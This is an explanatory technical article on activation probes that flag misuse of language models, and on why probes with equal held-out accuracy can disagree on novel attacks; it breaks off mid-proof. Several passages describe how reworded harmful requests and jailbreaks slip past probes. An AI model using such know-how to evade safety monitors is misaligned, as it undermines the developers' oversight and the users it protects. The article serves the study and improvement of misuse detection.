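# Disagreement among equally accurate activation probes on novel misuse attempts

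## What activation probes do and why equal accuracy can mislead

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal states while the model processes text. AI developers train such probes to flag misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They usually judge a probe by its in-distribution accuracy, measured on held-out examples from the same sources as its training data. Probes that score alike on this measure can still disagree about a novel misuse attempt, a harmful request whose topic, wording, format or attack method never appeared in the training data. Whether the attempt is detected then depends on which probe the developer happened to deploy.

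### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A mid-sized model uses a few thousand numbers per activation. Probes work because ordinary training tends to leave information about harm spread across these numbers, even though nobody designed a "harmful" entry.

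The simplest design is the linear probe. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use as a baseline, the probe takes the activations at one layer near the middle of the model. It multiplies each number in a token's activation by a weight and adds up the products, which gives that token a score. It then averages the token scores, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With $x_j$ for the activation of token $j$, $n$ for the number of tokens, $w$ for the weights and $b$ for the constant, the score is

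$$p=\sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j+b\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with scores of −1, 2 and 5, and $b$ is −0.5. The average is 2, adding $b$ gives 1.5, and the final score is about 0.82. The probe flags an input if its final score is above a chosen threshold, so it would flag this prompt at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

To set the probe's weights, a developer runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the language model, stores the activations, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the harmful prompts score high and the harmless ones low. This does not change the language model.

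Averaging is one way of pooling, the step that turns many tokens into a single score, but it suits a finished prompt better than a conversation in progress. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead smooths the scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that its probe can raise a flag while the model is still writing its answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) plots a running score over 19 consecutive tokens of a harmful request. The score starts near zero, rises as the request unfolds, and crosses the alert threshold partway through the user's message.

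Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the language model already computes. An alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. The AI developer Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model they monitored, with virtually no extra computation.

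Two examples from 2026 show how far activation probes have advanced. In January, Google DeepMind described its probes for cyber misuse, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and said the findings had informed the deployment of misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. In November, Reflection AI presented the Iris Cyber Probe, a classifier with roughly 350,000 trainable parameters that runs on top of its Beam model. Its developers integrated it into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models at scale. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% loss of output throughput in SGLang when the probe ran on an extra processor, and 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

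### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Imagine a test of one probe on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, with these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 1,070 out of 1,100, or 97.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flagged anything would reach 90.9% on the same requests.

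Even a false-positive rate of 2% makes most flags wrong when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a million requests would contain 100 harmful ones. The probe would catch 90 of those but also flag almost 20,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 220 would be correct. This is why developers try hard to avoid false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight errors on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

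Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one. If three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

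AUROC averages over every threshold, so probes with similar AUROC can still perform differently at the one threshold a developer uses. On a set of isolated cyber requests, Alfano and colleagues report two probes with AUROC of 0.955 and 0.956 whose recall was 74.6% and 81.1%. Part of that gap comes from where the thresholds fell, since the probe with the higher recall also flagged more of the harmless requests.

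But all of these measures are totals, so even two probes with the same recall and false-positive rate at their working thresholds may have caught different attacks.

### Two probes that tie in training

To see how that can happen, suppose an activation holds only two numbers. The first is 1 if a request has harmful intent, the second is 1 if it contains alarming words, and each is otherwise 0. The two numbers always match in the training data, because every harmful request contains alarming words, as in "How can I make some counterfeit money?", and no harmless request does.

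One probe (the intent probe) puts all its weight on the first number, and another (the word probe) puts all its weight on the second. Both are perfect on the training data and on any held-out data from the same sources.

Now let the requests change. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, had the language model Claude rewrite harmful requests the way a real person might type them, and the counterfeiting question became "tell me which printer turns out passable twenty pound notes at home". The intent is the same and the alarming word is gone. The opposite combination exists too. "How to kill a Python process" is a harmless question about stopping a computer program. In the toy world the verdicts are as follows:

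| Request | Harmful intent | Alarming words | Intent probe | Word probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making counterfeit money | 1 | 1 | Flag | Flag |
| An ordinary recipe | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass |
| A printer for passable twenty pound notes | 1 | 0 | Flag | Pass |
| Killing a Python process | 0 | 1 | Pass | Flag |

The first two rows are all that the training data contain, and the probes disagree on everything else.

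There are many more than two such probes. Suppose a probe gives the intent number a weight of $w_1$ and the word number a weight of $w_2$. We can leave out the sigmoid, since it does not change the order of the scores. Every harmful training request then scores $w_1+w_2$ and every harmless one scores 0, so any pair of weights with a positive sum classifies the training data perfectly if the threshold $t$ is between 0 and that sum. The printer request scores $w_1$, so a probe flags it only if $w_1$ is above $t$. With both weights at 1, a threshold of 0.5 catches it and a threshold of 1.5 misses it, though both thresholds classify all the training data correctly. More training examples of the same two types would not determine whether a probe flags the printer request, because they constrain only the sum of the weights, not how it is divided between them.

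This example is artificial, since real activations have thousands of dimensions and do not represent intent and vocabulary in separate ones. But harm and wording do coincide in real datasets. Wu and Wei took 14 public safety datasets and tried to predict the labels from the words alone, ignoring their order. This method reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on every dataset. The result does not prove that probes rely on words, but it does mean that a high score on many of these datasets is weak evidence that they rely on anything deeper.

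*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained probes with over 98% in-distribution accuracy, then made the harmful test prompts harmless but kept their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences, depending on the model and dataset. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, the probes flagged 17% or less. So the probes had at least partly learned the phrasing typical of harmful test sets. They had also learned vocabulary, since they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, including the Python question.

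Wang and colleagues took their harmless training prompts from general instruction datasets, which differ from the harmful prompts in topic and style as well as in harm. A probe could easily learn to separate the two sets by topic or style instead of harm. To counter this, developers of production probes add "hard negatives", harmless requests that look like attacks. The Gemini probes were trained on some, including questions about how famous security breaches worked. Hard negatives make a probe less reliant on the misleading cues its developers have thought of, but a novel misuse attempt may well exploit a cue they missed.

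### Shared and divergent failure

Machine learning has two terms for different parts of the situation in the toy example. The first, underspecification, is a property of the training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with similar held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on other inputs. In the toy example, checking only held-out performance gives no reason to prefer the intent probe to the word probe.

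In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) say a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity when competing models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. They count these conflicts on the training data. Taken literally, their definition excludes the two probes above, which agree on every training request. The conflicts that matter for misuse probes occur outside the training data, so the definition must be extended to cover them.

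High accuracy limits how often two probes can disagree on familiar data. When they classify an input differently, one of them must be wrong, so two probes that each err on 1% of a test set can disagree on at most 2% of it. Marx and colleagues prove a general form of this bound. The bound does not cover inputs from other sources, where error rates may be far higher. In the toy example, the probes go from complete agreement to complete disagreement in a single step.

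However, probes can fail on novel attacks without disagreeing. Suppose three probes each catch six out of ten new attacks, giving each a recall of 60%. In a shared failure, they all miss the same four, so swapping one probe for another or running all three at once changes nothing. The probes disagree only in a divergent failure, where each misses a different four and detection of most of the attacks depends on which probe is running.

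The toy example can produce either kind of failure. If the training procedure divides the weight arbitrarily between intent and words, different runs give different probes and the failure is divergent. But if a few labelling mistakes make alarming words match the labels slightly better than true intent does, the word probe is the most accurate one. Any procedure that works well will then find it, and every copy will fail to flag the printer request. D'Amour and colleagues make the same distinction for machine learning in general. They call a failure structural when the training data favour the wrong feature, and they expect identically trained predictors to share the resulting defect.

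When several features fit the training data equally well, a training procedure can also settle on the same one every time. Many probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours whichever feature shows up as larger numbers in the activations. If that feature is vocabulary, repeated training produces probes that agree perfectly but all miss misuse attempts worded in unfamiliar ways.

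Low disagreement therefore does not guarantee safety. One probe that Wang and colleagues trained on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had 99.4% accuracy in distribution but caught none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection. A second probe that also caught none would agree with it on every one of those requests. High disagreement shows that some of the verdicts are wrong, but not which ones.

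The two kinds of failure also need different fixes. A developer needs new training data or a different kind of monitor to fix a shared failure. When the failure is divergent, one of the candidate probes may already catch the attack, but the developer needs a way to identify that probe or combine it with the others. So it matters how many of the failures are divergent among probes that are equally accurate on held-out data, and whether a developer can tell before deployment, when nobody has yet written the attacks.

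## Choosing the probes to compare and measuring their disagreement

To find out how much depends on the choice of probe, a developer can train many probes, drop the clearly worse ones, and compare how the rest classify unfamiliar attacks. Most of this takes little compute, but careless choices can create disagreement unrelated to the attacks or hide disagreement that the attacks do cause.

### The procedure

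1. Run every prompt through the language model once and store the activations at each layer of interest. Include the training prompts, the held-out prompts and the novel attacks.
2. Train probes on a crossed grid, meaning every combination of several random seeds, samples of training prompts, layers and types of classifier.
3. Pick one false-positive rate, such as 1%, and one shared set of harmless prompts. Set each probe's threshold so that it flags exactly that share of the set.
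4. Measure each probe's recall on held-out harmful prompts from familiar sources. Keep the probes within a stated tolerance of the best one. They form the equally accurate set.
5. Run these probes on the new prompts, which should differ from the training data in a known way, and record every score and verdict separately.
6. Compute the disagreement and work out how much of it comes from each factor in the grid.

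Storing the activations makes the grid practical, because running a language model takes far more compute than running a probe. It also removes a source of noise. Graphics processors round numbers differently depending on how many prompts they handle at once, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations on two runs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured this effect with 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using sentiment and spam data. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed between runs. When they read the 20th token of the model's own output, 2.8% changed, mostly because the rounding had changed the text the model wrote. Retraining every probe on the same stored activations with the same seed reproduced the accuracies exactly. A developer whose probes read the model's answers should therefore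 store one answer per prompt and use it for every probe.

The shared false-positive rate matters because a score of 0.5 rarely means the same thing for different probes. At that threshold, one probe might flag 0.1% of harmless prompts and another 3%, and they would then disagree on many attacks simply because the second flags prompts more readily.

Training a probe for every combination of factors lets the developer measure the effect of each factor separately. Five seeds, five prompt samples, four layers and three classifiers give 300 probes and 44,850 pairs. In 600 of those pairs, the two probes differ only in their seed, so their average disagreement measures the effect of the seed. The same calculation works for the other factors. The four averages need not add up to the total disagreement, because changing the prompt sample may matter at one layer but not at another.

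The tolerance will remove some probes and leave gaps in the grid, so each average should be reported with the number of pairs it includes. Some combinations will also produce identical probes. Regularised logistic regression has a single best solution, so it returns the same probe for every seed, and five copies provide no more information than one.

Selecting probes and measuring their disagreement also require separate data. Probes selected for high accuracy on a set of prompts will agree on most of those prompts, so measuring disagreement there gives too low a figure. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which studies forecasting models, avoids this by selecting the equally accurate models on validation data and computing every disagreement statistic on separate test data.

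### How equal "equally accurate" can be

Suppose a probe flags 970 of 1,000 held-out harmful prompts. Its measured recall is 97%, but another 1,000 prompts from the same sources would give a slightly different number. The 95% interval is roughly

$$0.97\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.97\times0.03}{1000}}\approx0.97\pm0.011$$

or about one percentage point either way. A probe that scored 96.5% on the same test could easily be the better one. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 4,500 harmful prompts, and a tenth of a point would take more than 110,000.

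Testing both probes on the same prompts makes it somewhat easier to tell them apart, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference between them. If they disagree on 20 of the 1,000 prompts, the interval for the difference in recall is about 0.9 points either way, which is still too wide to separate 97% from 96.5%. Being the best of 300 probes also takes some luck, so the top probe's measured recall probably overstates its true recall. A tolerance set relative to that measured recall is therefore stricter than it looks.

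The tolerance should therefore be no smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Marx and colleagues recommend making it wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment, and estimating that width by bootstrapping (recomputing the result on many random resamples of the data) or cross-validation. If the tolerance is too wide, the set also includes probes that really are worse, and some of the disagreement reflects differences in quality. A sensible precaution is to report the results at several tolerances, such as half a point, one point and two points.

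The choice of probes also depends on which performance measure has to be equal. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) allows the set to be defined by AUROC, training loss or calibration, which is how well the scores match observed frequencies. For a misuse probe, the natural choice is recall at the working false-positive rate, because probes with equal AUROC can differ by several points in recall at that rate.

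### Measures of disagreement

Write $f_0$ for the probe that the developer would deploy, $S$ for the equally accurate set, and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the new prompts. A verdict is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The disagreement rate of two probes $f$ and $g$ is the share of prompts on which their verdicts differ:

$$D(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)\neq g(x_i)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Marx and colleagues define two measures for a whole set of models:

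$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{g\in S}D(f_0,g)$$

$$\text{ambiguity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{g\in S}\mathbb{1}[g(x_i)\neq f_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that could change by swapping in a single probe from the set. Ambiguity is the share of prompts whose verdict would change under at least one probe in the set, so it is never lower than discrepancy. Here we choose the set using familiar data and compute both measures on new prompts $x_i$. Neither measure needs labels, so a developer can also apply them to real traffic that nobody has reviewed.

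A small example by Marx and colleagues shows how far apart the two measures can be. It has 100 data points with two yes-or-no features, and no linear classifier can get all of them right. The best ones make 25 errors, and there are four of them:

| Features | Points | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
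| 0, 1 | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |

Any two of the classifiers differ on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because whichever classifier is deployed, each point gets a different prediction from at least one of the others.

Ambiguity is a weak measure for a large set of probes because it treats a prompt on which one probe out of 300 disagrees with the rest the same as a prompt that splits them 150 to 150. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each input a conflict ratio, the share of models on the minority side, which runs from 0 to 0.5. It then counts only the inputs whose ratio exceeds a chosen level. If that level is 0.4, for example, a prompt counts only if more than 40% of the probes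 disagree with the majority.

Verdicts also don't show how close a score was to the threshold. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give an example of two risk models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but assign one person risks of 9.3% and 40.0%. They therefore record the range between the lowest and highest scores that competing models give each case, and call two scores conflicting when they differ by more than a chosen amount. Scores from different types of classifier may not share a scale. One remedy is to convert each score to its percentile among the shared harmless prompts before comparing them.

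The last measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two probes flag shares $r$ and $s$ of the prompts, and $p_o=1-D$ is their observed agreement, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=rs+(1-r)(1-s)$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement of two probes that flag prompts independently at those rates. Kappa is 1 for identical verdicts, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for less agreement than chance.

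Correcting for chance agreement makes a big difference. Suppose two probes disagree on 5% of attacks. If both have a recall of 60%, chance agreement is 52% and kappa is about 0.90, so they miss nearly the same attacks. If both have a recall of 97%, chance agreement is 94.2% and kappa is only 0.14, so they mostly miss different attacks.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used kappa to compare the errors of image classifiers and people. They found that neural networks of different designs made mistakes on the same images more consistently than people did, which is a reason not to assume that probes will fail independently. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain kappa more intuitively. For two equally accurate classifiers, a kappa of 0.9 is what we would expect if the second copied 90% of its answers from the first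 and answered the rest independently with the same accuracy.

But kappa is a poor guide when recall is very high or very low. If one probe catches every attack or none, and the other catches only some, kappa is exactly zero. If both catch every attack or both catch none, the formula divides by zero. Unequal recalls also limit how high kappa can go. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a cap of $(1-d)^2/(1+d^2)$ for a gap of $d$, so probes whose recalls differ by 20 points cannot exceed about 0.62 however similar their errors are. Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues find that its 95% interval still spans about 0.2 with 400 test cases. It is best to report kappa with a bootstrap interval, alongside the plain disagreement rate and both recalls.

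### Conflict in real data, and the limit on it

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to eight datasets for predicting the behaviour of criminal defendants, such as whether someone would be rearrested. On one dataset, derived from ProPublica's investigation of the COMPAS risk tool, the most accurate linear classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training data. At a tolerance of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17% and the ambiguity was 44%, meaning that the predictions for 44% of people depended on which near-best classifier made them. Across the eight datasets, ambiguity at this tolerance ranged from 4% to 53%. The COMPAS classifier that changed the most training predictions also changed 15.1% of predictions on a separate test set.

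These figures come from an exact search over all linear classifiers. The tables have about 20 features, while an activation has thousands of numbers, and the outcome is much harder to predict than harm in a typical safety dataset. The figures show that classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can disagree on many cases, but they don't estimate how much misuse probes disagree.

For familiar data, Marx and colleagues put a general limit on the conflict. If the deployed model has error rate $R$ and every competitor has an error rate of at most $R+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, then

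$$\text{discrepancy}\le 2R+\epsilon$$

This follows because every conflict is an error by one of the two models, and their errors make up at most $R$ and $R+\epsilon$ of the data. In the four-classifier example the bound is 50%, which the classifiers reach. For the COMPAS data it is 66.4%, far above the actual 17%. For a probe with an error rate of 1% and a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points, the bound is 2.5%.

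The 2.5% limit on disagreement applies only to familiar prompts, because the tolerance doesn't restrict error rates on novel attacks. If each probe misses 40% of the novel attacks, the two could disagree on up to 80% of them.

### The possible range on new attacks

On a set that contains only attacks, we can work out exactly how much two probes could disagree given their recalls. Let the recalls be $r$ and $s$, and let $q$ be the share of attacks that both probes catch. The first probe alone catches $r-q$ and the second alone catches $s-q$, so

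$$D=r+s-2q$$

The overlap $q$ is at most the smaller of the two recalls, $r$ and $s$, so the disagreement is at least $|r-s|$. Probes with recalls of 80% and 65%, for example, must disagree on at least 15% of the attacks. The overlap is at least the larger of zero and $r+s-1$, which sets the maximum disagreement. When both probes have recall $r$, the disagreement therefore lies between 0 and $2\min(r,1-r)$, and it is $2r(1-r)$ if they miss attacks independently.

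| Recall of both probes | Minimum disagreement | If misses are independent | Maximum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% | 48% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 32% | 40% |

Two probes with 60% recall can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 80% of attacks. With ten attacks, they reach the maximum if one misses attacks 1 to 4 and the other misses 5 to 8, because they then disagree on eight. A third probe that misses 9, 10 and any two others would raise the ambiguity to 100%, even though all three have the same recall.

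The maximum possible disagreement rate is highest at 50% recall and falls on either side. So if the probes disagree less on one type of attack than on another, they may be more alike on that type, or they may all just miss more of those attacks. Comparing kappa and each probe's recall across the attack types can distinguish these explanations.

### Separating thresholds from rankings

Two probes can disagree because they rank prompts differently, or because they rank them the same way but use different thresholds. The distinction matters because moving a threshold is much easier than training a better probe.

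Even if every threshold gives a false-positive rate of 1% on the shared harmless prompts, the rates may differ on unfamiliar ones. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) measures how false-positive rates change across 20 domains. The direction a detector learned in one domain worked almost as well in others, with an average AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.952 in the original domain. The thresholds transferred less well. A threshold that gave 5% false positives in one domain gave a median of 7% in others, and 26% or more in about one in twenty pairs of domains.

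Sometimes a probe ranks new inputs wrongly, so resetting its threshold helps little. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tests probes on safety benchmarks that combine images and text. Probes moved to a different benchmark, with their thresholds reset for 5% false positives, caught only 6% to 14% of the harmful inputs. Choosing the thresholds using the test labels raised this only to 7% to 15%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89%, so the activations contained the information needed to detect many of these inputs, but the old probes ranked them wrongly. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) likewise finds that resetting the threshold leaves a large error on closely matched harmful and harmless requests.

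Most cases will probably fall between these two. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports a detector that caught 3% of a set of jailbreaks at the threshold carried over from familiar data and 25% at the best possible threshold. A better threshold would have recovered many of the misses, but three quarters of the attacks would still have gone undetected.

For a pair of probes, the direction of the conflicts is informative. If both rank all the prompts in the same order, the one with the lower bar flags everything that the other flags and perhaps some more, so every conflict runs the same way. Let $b$ be the share of prompts that only the first probe flags and $c$ the share that only the second flags. Then

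$$D=b+c=|b-c|+2\min(b,c)$$

The first term is the gap between the two flagging rates, which a difference in thresholds alone could produce. The second term counts swaps, where each probe flags something the other passes, which can happen only if the probes rank inputs differently. If two probes have recalls of 70% and 60% and disagree on 30% of the attacks, the gap accounts for 10 percentage points of the disagreement and swaps account for the other 20.

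Swaps are easy to overlook because they cancel out in the totals. In Khatri's comparison of repeated runs at the 20th output token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. The share of verdicts that changed, 2.76%, was about nine times the average change in accuracy, 0.31 points.

A developer can also repeat the comparison after resetting the thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a paper on jailbreak detectors that judge each prompt against reference examples, describes a similar protocol. It recalibrates the threshold for every set of reference examples, then reports the change in AUROC (the ranking) separately from the change in recall at the fixed false-positive budget (the working point). It also checks the actual false-positive rate on other harmless data. For misuse probes, the developer would set each threshold again using harmless prompts of the new kind. Any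 disagreement that disappears was caused by the thresholds, while the rest would persist even with perfect calibration for the new traffic. A developer is unlikely to achieve that calibration before the attack has appeared.

### Identical scores on every stored prompt

Two probes can go further than equal accuracy and give exactly the same score to every prompt that the developer has stored, yet still disagree on a new one. The reason is geometric. Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. Suppose a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every stored activation, and add some multiple $c$ of it to a linear probe's weights $w$. The score of an activation $x$, before the constant and the sigmoid, becomes

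$$(w+cu)\cdot x=w\cdot x+c\,(u\cdot x)$$

The last term is zero for every stored activation, so recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same on the training, held-out and calibration data. It can take any value for a new activation.

Suppose each activation has three numbers. A stored harmful prompt has the activation (2, 1, 1) and a stored harmless one has (0, 3, 3). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) scores them 2 and 0. The direction (0, 1, −1) is orthogonal to both activations, so subtracting it from the first probe's weights gives a second probe, (1, −1, 1), with the same scores. If a new attack has the activation (2, 3, 1), the first probe scores it 2 and the second scores it 0. At a threshold of 1, only the first probe flags it.

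Many such directions exist when data are scarce. If a developer has 2,000 stored prompts, each averaged into one activation of 4,096 numbers, at least 2,096 independent directions are orthogonal to all of them. For any new activation that is not a linear combination of the stored ones, some linear probe matches the deployed probe on all the stored data but classifies the new prompt the opposite way. The ambiguity over all possible linear probes would therefore be 100% on such prompts.

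This argument is limited, because with enough varied prompts the stored activations span the whole space, and no direction is exactly orthogonal to all of them. But the activations may still hardly vary in some directions, and changing a probe's weights along those would leave its measured scores almost unchanged.

The bigger limit is that ordinary training is unlikely to add an orthogonal component. Each training step adds a combination of the training activations to a linear probe's weights. Ranade and Sahai (2026) note in *The Fourth Quadrant* that a linear probe whose weights all start at zero therefore stays within the span of its training data, which is the set of all such combinations. If the weights start at random values, the part outside the span stays frozen at its starting value, as Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient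 Descent*. A penalty on large weights would shrink that part towards zero.

A developer also shouldn't expect to gain from adding an arbitrary component outside the span of the training activations. Ranade and Sahai prove that, in a regression problem much simpler than misuse detection, such a component brings no improvement on average over the possibilities consistent with the data. The intuition carries over to misuse detection because the training data contain no information about which way to push the weights outside the span.

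Training can also leave differences inside the span. Tarmoun and colleagues show that with large training steps, some weight components unrelated to the best separating direction can persist however long training runs, even though the probe approaches that direction in the limit. Different training data also give different weights. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten logistic probes trained on different samples of 500 comments from the same dataset had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means orthogonal directions. Probes with similarity this low can still give similar verdicts, because their weights may differ mainly in directions that no real prompt uses. The procedure therefore compares verdicts rather than weights.

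### How many probes are enough

The set of all conceivable probes is too large to be useful, so it is more practical to compare probes that a developer might actually have trained. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the sample of models that a given training procedure reaches. It also distinguishes the number of near-best models from how much their predictions conflict, because a thousand near-copies would form a large set with hardly any conflict.

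The variety of the probes being compared matters more than how many there are. Marx and colleagues also tried a quick method on the COMPAS data, training 1,100 logistic regression models that differed only in the strength and type of their weight penalty. They found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%, compared with 17% and 44% from the exact search. They concluded that such a pool can reveal conflict but cannot rule it out.

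More varied pools give much better estimates of conflict. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained decision trees on artificial data in which they knew that half the test points were impossible to predict. Ten thousand trees with varied settings but the same training data badly underestimated the conflict, while 200 trees came close to the true value when each was trained on its own random resample of the data. On a version of the COMPAS data, the ambiguity was 0.48 for 500 varied trees and 0.52 for a complete list of more than two million near-best trees. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, reach a similar result with language models. Groups of modest size closely reproduced the full equally accurate set's decisions about which cases to send to a human reviewer.

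It is less clear which kind of variety matters most for probes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) trained linear probes on frozen features from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Probes with different random starting weights agreed much less on shifted images than on familiar ones. When the data subset or data order varied instead, the gap was much smaller. This is nearly the opposite of the result for decision trees, where resampling the data exposed the conflict. Until someone settles this for misuse probes, it seems safest to vary both the starting weights and the data, which takes little compute when the activations are already stored.

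A simple calculation gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose a certain share of the probes that a training procedure can return would change the verdict on a particular attack. If a developer draws probes independently, the chance of including at least one of them is:

| Share of probes that would change the verdict | 10 probes | 50 probes | 300 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99% | over 99% |
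| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |

Fifty varied probes are therefore enough to find most of the attacks whose detection is seriously in doubt, but not those that only a rare probe would classify differently. The real chances of finding an attack of either kind are somewhat lower, because many probes from a grid share a layer or a prompt sample and so are not fully independent.

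The table also shows why ambiguity tends to rise as the set grows: an extra probe can add conflicts but never remove them. So a comparison between, say, the effect of seeds and the effect of layers should use the same number of probes for each. The average disagreement between pairs has no such tendency. Unanimity is more convincing when the set contains more probes. If 50 independent probes all give an attack the same verdict, up to about 6% of the probes that the procedure could have produced might give the opposite one, at 95% confidence.

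## Varying the random seed

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator. Training code makes the same random choices whenever it uses the same seed, and different ones when the seed changes. Retraining with new seeds is the easiest way to produce more probes. A developer rarely has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so a verdict that changes with the seed is a matter of luck.

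The random seed can determine the probe's initial weights, the order of the examples if training uses small batches, and how the prompts are split between training and test sets. Of these, only a new split changes the data, giving each probe different training prompts and a different test set.

Published results often mix the effects of the data split and the initial weights. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which studies probes for moral content, uses a single seed to set both, so the variation between seeds reflects both.

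A new split of the data can change a probe's measured performance even if the probe hardly changes. In an attempt to reproduce Apollo Research's deception probes on smaller models, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed used for the split. The held-out set had only about 17 honest dialogues, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by about 0.06, which is most of the difference between the lowest and highest scores. To measure disagreement between probes, a developer should therefore fix the test prompts and vary only the training.

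### Why the seed should not matter for logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard way to train a linear probe. Let $x_i$ be the pooled activation of training prompt $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the prompt is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. Leaving out the constant $b$, regularised logistic regression looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$J(w)=\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

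The sum is small when harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. The last term penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

Only one set of weights can reach the minimum. To see why, suppose that two different sets, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both reach it, and consider the weights halfway between them, $m=(w_1+w_2)/2$. Under $m$, each prompt's score is the average of its scores under $w_1$ and $w_2$. The loss for each prompt is a convex function of its score, meaning that the curve never bends downward, so the loss at the average score is no higher than the average of the two losses. The penalty at $m$ is strictly lower than the average of the two penalties, because

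$$\lVert m\rVert^2=\frac{\lVert w_1\rVert^2+\lVert w_2\rVert^2}{2}-\frac{\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2}{4}$$

So $J(m)$ is lower than the supposed minimum by at least $\frac{\lambda}{8}\lVert w_1-w_2\rVert^2$, which is a contradiction.

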